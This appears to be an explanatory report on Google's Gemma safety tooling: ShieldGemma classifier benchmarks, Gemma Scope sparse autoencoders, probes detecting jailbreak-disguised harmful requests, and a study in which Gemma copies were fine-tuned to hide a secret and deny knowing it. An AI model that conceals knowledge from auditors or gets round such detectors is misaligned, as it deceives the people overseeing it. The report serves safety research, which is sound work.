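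ShieldGemma's synthetic training data was English only, yet it handles other languages better than some rival classifiers. On ordinary safety prompts in the Southeast Asian test, the 9B model scored 86.0 in English and 83.2 in the local languages. In the Qwen team's tests on another set of prompts, its F1 fell from 75.8 in English to 50.9 in Arabic, while WildGuard's fell from 93.9 to 17.3. ShieldGemma has more trouble with local taboos than with other languages. On requests for content that breaks those taboos, the 9B model scored 52.2 in English and 55.7 in the local languages, and the other classifiers also did badly.

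How well ShieldGemma detects harmful text depends on which harms its policies cover. *HoloAegis* (2026) reports a test of the 2B model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes phishing, copyright and psychological manipulation. ShieldGemma scored 0.34, compared with 0.86 on ToxicChat, because its standard policies don't cover those harms. These scores are the chance that the classifier rates a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A developer can write a new policy into the prompt, but would need to test how well the model follows it.

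ShieldGemma did very well in a narrower test on high-risk medical questions, reported in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). ShieldGemma 2B and Llama Guard 3 1B each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but ShieldGemma wrongly blocked 1.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 6.4% for Llama Guard. That difference matters because most real questions are harmless. If 100 questions in 100,000 were harmful, ShieldGemma would wrongly block about 1,300 harmless questions and Llama Guard about 6,400.

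### ShieldGemma 2, for images

Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) announced the image classifier ShieldGemma 2 in *Safer and Multimodal* on 12 March 2025, the day Gemma 3 came out. ShieldGemma 2 is a fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B that scores images in the same way, against policies on sexual content, dangerous content and violence. It can check images that users upload or that an image generator produces.

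According to the team's paper, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the training set combined about 10,000 generated images per policy with 120,000 real ones from the web. This time Gemini labeled the images instead of human raters. That makes it easier to add a policy, but the classifier also learns Gemini's mistakes.

ShieldGemma 2 reached F1 scores of 88.6 for sexual content, 93.7 for danger and 85.0 for violence on the team's own test images, compared with 80.3, 91.0 and 57.3 for GPT-4o mini. The team also tested the models on UnsafeBench, a public dataset they relabelled to fit Google's policies. ShieldGemma 2 scored 64.2 on its sexual images, again higher than the other models tested. It flagged every violation among the dangerous images, while GPT-4o mini and the plain Gemma 3 flagged 80%, but ShieldGemma 2 also raised somewhat more false alarms.

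Outside tests of ShieldGemma 2 have had mixed results. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper from the developers of a child-safety filter, reports a score of 76.7 on UnsafeBench's sexual images, better than Google's own figure. Google had relabelled the images, leaving far fewer that counted as violations, which may explain the difference. *SingGuard* (2026), a rival developer's comparison on six image datasets, reports an average of 70.8 for ShieldGemma 2 and 78.1 for LlavaGuard, which had scored well below ShieldGemma 2 in Google's tests.

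*Going PLACES* (2026) describes a harder test, using images that participants in the Global South had judged harmful. ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe at a threshold of 0.5. Some of those images probably showed harms that its three policies don't cover, but the policies do cover sexually explicit content, where the model did worst.

The team also notes that ShieldGemma 2 checks one image at a time, so it can't assess conversations that mix images and text, and that it isn't designed to catch a harmless image that becomes harmful because of the words printed on it.

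### No successor yet

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* product page listed only two generations of ShieldGemma, the text models based on Gemma 2 and the image model based on Gemma 3. Developers can still use them with Gemma 4, since a classifier needs only the model's output. However, Gemma 4's smaller models also accept sound, which neither generation can check directly.

Competitors have continued to release safety classifiers, including a 3B model from the French company Mistral, released on 4 August 2026, that handles text and images together. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that the developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question and the model scores the two answers, much as ShieldGemma does. Mistral trained it on sets of easily confused policies so that it would follow new policies closely, which is where ShieldGemma most needs improvement.

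### What the tools cannot do

ShieldGemma is a separate program that runs beside the main model, so a deployer can leave it out without fine-tuning anything or breaking a safeguard. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* for the image version only recommends using it as a filter. Deployers can also leave out the SynthID watermark. A fraudster running Gemma at home will use neither, and Google accepted in 2024 that it could not prevent malicious fine-tuning.

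In the toolkit, Google advises developers to take a "system-level approach" to safety that covers the whole application, in which they set policies, tune and test the model, filter its inputs and outputs, and tell users about its limits. This is good advice for a company with customers and a reputation to protect, because even the best-trained model will sometimes fail and the company knows its users better than Google does. But while the approach helps with accidents, it doesn't address deliberate misuse.

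Developers willing to use ShieldGemma also need other safeguards. None of its six policies covers false statements, so it probably would not have stopped Gemma's invented accusation against Senator Blackburn. Preventing that would have required a different filter, such as one that blocks questions about real people.

Google does not appear to have published figures on how many developers use the toolkit or the classifiers. The *shieldgemma-2-4b-it* listing on Replicate, a hosting service, showed 259 runs of the image model by March 2026. That is a tiny number, but it excludes runs by people who download the model and use it privately. Researchers do use ShieldGemma as a baseline, though sometimes they only copy old scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026), for example, takes its ShieldGemma response results from the Qwen team's report.

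There is better evidence that people build safety filters from Gemma itself. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes work by Google DeepMind and GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, on small Gemma models that detect scams in private chats. The models run on the user's device, so no messages go to the cloud.

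## What is Gemma Scope, and has it helped safety research?

Gemma Scope is a free set of tools from Google DeepMind for studying what happens inside Gemma as it processes text. The first version came out in July 2024 for Gemma 2, and the second in December 2025 for Gemma 3. Researchers have used it to defend models against misuse and to uncover facts that a model had learned to conceal. But in 2025 its makers found that a much simpler method was better at spotting harmful requests. That method also needs access to a model's internals, so open weights have probably done more for safety research than Gemma Scope has.

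### Why researchers need a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model arrives at its answers. The text of a reply can be misleading, because a model may give the right answer for a bad reason or deny having information that affects its other replies. Researchers therefore study activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each piece of text. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations change with every word.

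API customers don't usually see a model's activations. A researcher with the weights can record all of them, and can change one partway through the calculation to see how the reply changes.

The numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because one number may be high for several unrelated subjects. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives a common explanation, called superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a direction (a pattern across many numbers), and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network designed to untangle them. It rewrites the activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise.

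### How a sparse autoencoder works

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the design that both versions use. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of features, f:

f = JumpReLU(Wx + b)

The autoencoder learns the numbers in W and b. Each row of W measures how strongly x points in one direction. Each feature has its own learned threshold, and JumpReLU keeps values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

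A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x. It multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise:

loss = (squared error of the approximation) + λ × (number of active features)

A larger λ makes each active feature more costly, so the autoencoder uses fewer of them and accepts a rougher approximation.

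As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 3.5), and the autoencoder has three features. "French" has the direction (1, 0), "cooking" has (0, 1), and "French cooking" has (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder use the same directions, b and the decoder's constant are zero, and every threshold is 4.

1. The encoder gets 3 for French, 3.5 for cooking, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.6 for French cooking.
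2. JumpReLU turns the 3 and the 3.5 into zeros and keeps the 4.6, so f = (0, 0, 4.6).
3. The decoder computes 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), which is close to x.
4. The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. If λ is 0.1, the one active feature adds 0.1, for a loss of 0.19.

Using "French" and "cooking" instead would rebuild x exactly, but the penalty for two active features would be 0.2, so training would favour the single combined feature. If λ were 0.05, training would favour the two separate features, with a loss of 0.10 compared with 0.14 for the combined feature.

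The features therefore depend partly on how the researchers set λ, and may not be the concepts the model uses. Lieberum and colleagues think it is plausible that this penalty leads large autoencoders to learn common combinations of concepts instead of new concepts.

Training doesn't label the features. To find out what one means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They can also turn a feature up and see how Gemma's output changes. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the second version, Gemma normally replies that it has no personal preferences, but replies that it loves plundering when its "pirate" features are turned up.

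### The 2024 release

Training autoencoders for a whole model is expensive, and Lieberum and colleagues wanted to spare other researchers the cost. Earlier work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, often in a model that outsiders could not examine. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers covered | Features per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
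| 2B, pretrained | All 26 | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| 9B, pretrained | All 42 | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| 27B, pretrained | 3 of 46 | About 131,000 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 3 of 42 | About 16,000 or 131,000 |

The largest autoencoders cover only a few layers. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 autoencoders counting the versions with different settings of λ. The team used over a fifth of the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

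The team tested the autoencoders by replacing Gemma's real activations with the autoencoders' approximations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared this decline with the average number of active features, since using more features makes a good approximation easier. The approximations were best on mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the autoencoders were trained mainly on English.

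The autoencoders for the pretrained 9B model also worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version, so researchers can use them to study refusals.

In a separate study, human raters found the features about as easy to interpret as those from two competing designs. But Lieberum and colleagues warned that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. A good approximation with readable features may still have little practical use.

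Interpretability researchers led this work, rather than the leaders of Gemma. Tom Lieberum led the writing and evaluation, Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the JumpReLU design and led the training, and Neel Nanda coordinated the launch. Nanda, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan provided leadership and advice. Armand Joulin and Clément Farabet are not listed as authors, and Tris Warkentin appears only in the acknowledgements, for helping integrate the tools with Gemma.

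### Gemma Scope 2

The second version covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, both pretrained and instruction-tuned. Google DeepMind believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Callum McDougall did most of the work, with advice from Nanda.

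The main addition is a set of tools for following a calculation through the model. A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point, while a transcoder uses a few active features to predict the output of one of the model's processing steps from its input. Researchers can then trace which earlier features contributed to a later one. The release also includes crosscoders for finding features spread over four layers and, for the two smallest models, transcoders that work across all layers.

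The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) also explains how the team improved the training. They penalised features that were active too often, because these tend to be harder to interpret, and eliminated any that were active on more than 10% of the text. For the chat models, they trained the autoencoders further on replies that Gemma had written. For the 2024 release, they had only put ordinary documents into a chat format.

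Google DeepMind hopes researchers will use the tools to study jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), invented facts, flattery of the user, and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal activity. The announcement shows a feature that responds to online scams, with examples such as "Nigerian Prince". Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demo lets people explore safety-related features of the 27B model in a browser.

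Google does not appear to have released a version of Gemma Scope for Gemma 4. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* product page still presented the Gemma 3 tools, and in August Google's documentation offered only those and the original set for Gemma 2. Outsiders have begun making their own tools for Gemma 4. In June, Chanin (2026) published an autoencoder for the 31B model in *Gemma 4 SAEs*. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how models refuse dangerous biology questions, trained its own for the smallest Gemma 4 model.

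### A simpler method did better

Scaling up sparse autoencoders had been one of the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals. In 2025 the team reported that the autoencoders had done poorly on a practical safety task, and it stopped prioritizing basic research on them.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how well sparse autoencoders and a linear probe detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, it classifies the request as harmful. The probe is trained on labelled examples, takes very little compute and needs no autoencoder.

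The team expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The researchers trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 examples, using activations from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The harmful and harmless requests came from two public datasets, and the researchers disguised some of the harmful ones with four jailbreaks. The hard test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

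The linear probe scored 0.999 on the hard test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the hard test. Training the autoencoders further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoders' approximations scored 0.048 lower on the hard test than one trained on the real activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chats.

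The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data, which helped the linear probe too.

Another group reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The group could also find flaws in datasets without using autoencoders.

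Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test was a poor way to judge autoencoders. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. Marks thought autoencoders were more promising where people use their own understanding of the features. For example, if a classifier wrongly relies on gender, a researcher could find the gender features and switch them off without collecting new labelled data. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had also worked well in that case.

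In the same exchange, the team replied that it had based its decision on several failed applications and known flaws, and that people care about detecting harmful intent. The team thought the large gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

Marks is right that the experiment doesn't show that the features are meaningless. But it does show that a developer who knows which danger to look for, and has labelled examples of it, should try a linear probe first. Autoencoders are more promising for finding problems that people haven't thought to label, as with the question marks.

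That also helps explain why the team released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that basic research on autoencoders is no longer a priority, but that the team hopes the tools will be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues write that good outside research using the first version encouraged them. They are now more interested in debugging strange behaviour than in new autoencoder designs. However, their published tests measure how well the tools approximate and explain activations, not whether the tools help with a safety task.

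### Uncovering secrets and blocking jailbreaks

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) tested whether interpretability tools could reveal something that a model denies knowing. The study is only partly independent, since three of its authors also worked on Gemma Scope.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B to keep a secret. Some copies gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Others answered questions as though the user were a particular gender, male or female, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The researchers also trained a Llama model to follow coded instructions without revealing them.

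When the auditor saw replies to ordinary questions, information from the autoencoders generally helped it guess the secret. The same kind of information from the original Gemma model did not help, which suggests that the tools had detected traces of the secret itself.

When the questions asked for the secret directly, the most effective methods used only text. In one, the researchers started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. Such methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instructions. The autoencoders helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret. No method did well on the secret word in this test.

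Google DeepMind lists a study on identifying models' secrets among the research that the first Gemma Scope enabled. The tools contributed to the study, but the methods that worked best did not require them.

The jailbreak defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) is stronger evidence that autoencoders are useful. The researchers, from Apple and ETH Zurich, used ready-made autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

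They first recorded which features were active on the words of a harmful request. They then put the same words inside a jailbreak and looked for features that consistently changed. To defend the model, they shifted those features back by the average change, multiplied by a strength the user can adjust. They learned the shifts from 2,020 pairs of prompts and tested them on 4,848, including kinds of jailbreak not in the training set.

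On all four models, this balanced safety and general ability better than making the same kind of shift directly in the raw activations. It preserved knowledge, instruction-following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons, and tied in the other. The finished defence also takes little compute to run, because for any fixed setting it amounts to adding one list of numbers to each activation.

The 2025 negative results showed the need for this kind of comparison with a simpler method, and here the autoencoders did better. A method that retrains the model reached higher safety on three of the four models, but it used about twice as much training data and users cannot adjust its strength afterwards. The researchers did not compare their defence with a linear probe that blocks harmful requests, which might work just as well.

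### What this research needed from Google

The Gemma Team said in 2024 that publishing weights would help safety research. These studies support that claim, but each kind of research needed a different type of access.

| Work | Needs a model's internals? | Needs autoencoders? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a secret by starting the model's reply | No, if the API allows it | No |
| Detecting harmful requests with a linear probe | Yes | No |
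| Blocking jailbreaks by shifting features | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary API customer could not have built the probe or the jailbreak defence. The secret-keeping experiment also required fine-tuning, although some companies offer that through an API.

However, researchers did not necessarily need Google's weights. The marginal-risk argument applies to benefits too, so Gemma adds less to safety research if researchers can use other open models. Assogba and colleagues got their main result on Llama and Qwen as well as Gemma, using autoencoders that other groups had published. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a newer set of autoencoders for Qwen. Gemma Scope's main contribution was to cover every layer of several models, which few universities could have afforded.

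These studies also used small models, while the most capable models remain closed. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally get only text access to models before release. Researchers can develop a method on Gemma, but they depend on the companies that own the closed models to try it on those that may pose the greatest risks.

Google could have supported much of this work without publishing the weights, by letting approved researchers read and change activations on its servers. But Google would then have chosen who could take part, and Chanin would have needed its permission to build an autoencoder for Gemma 4.
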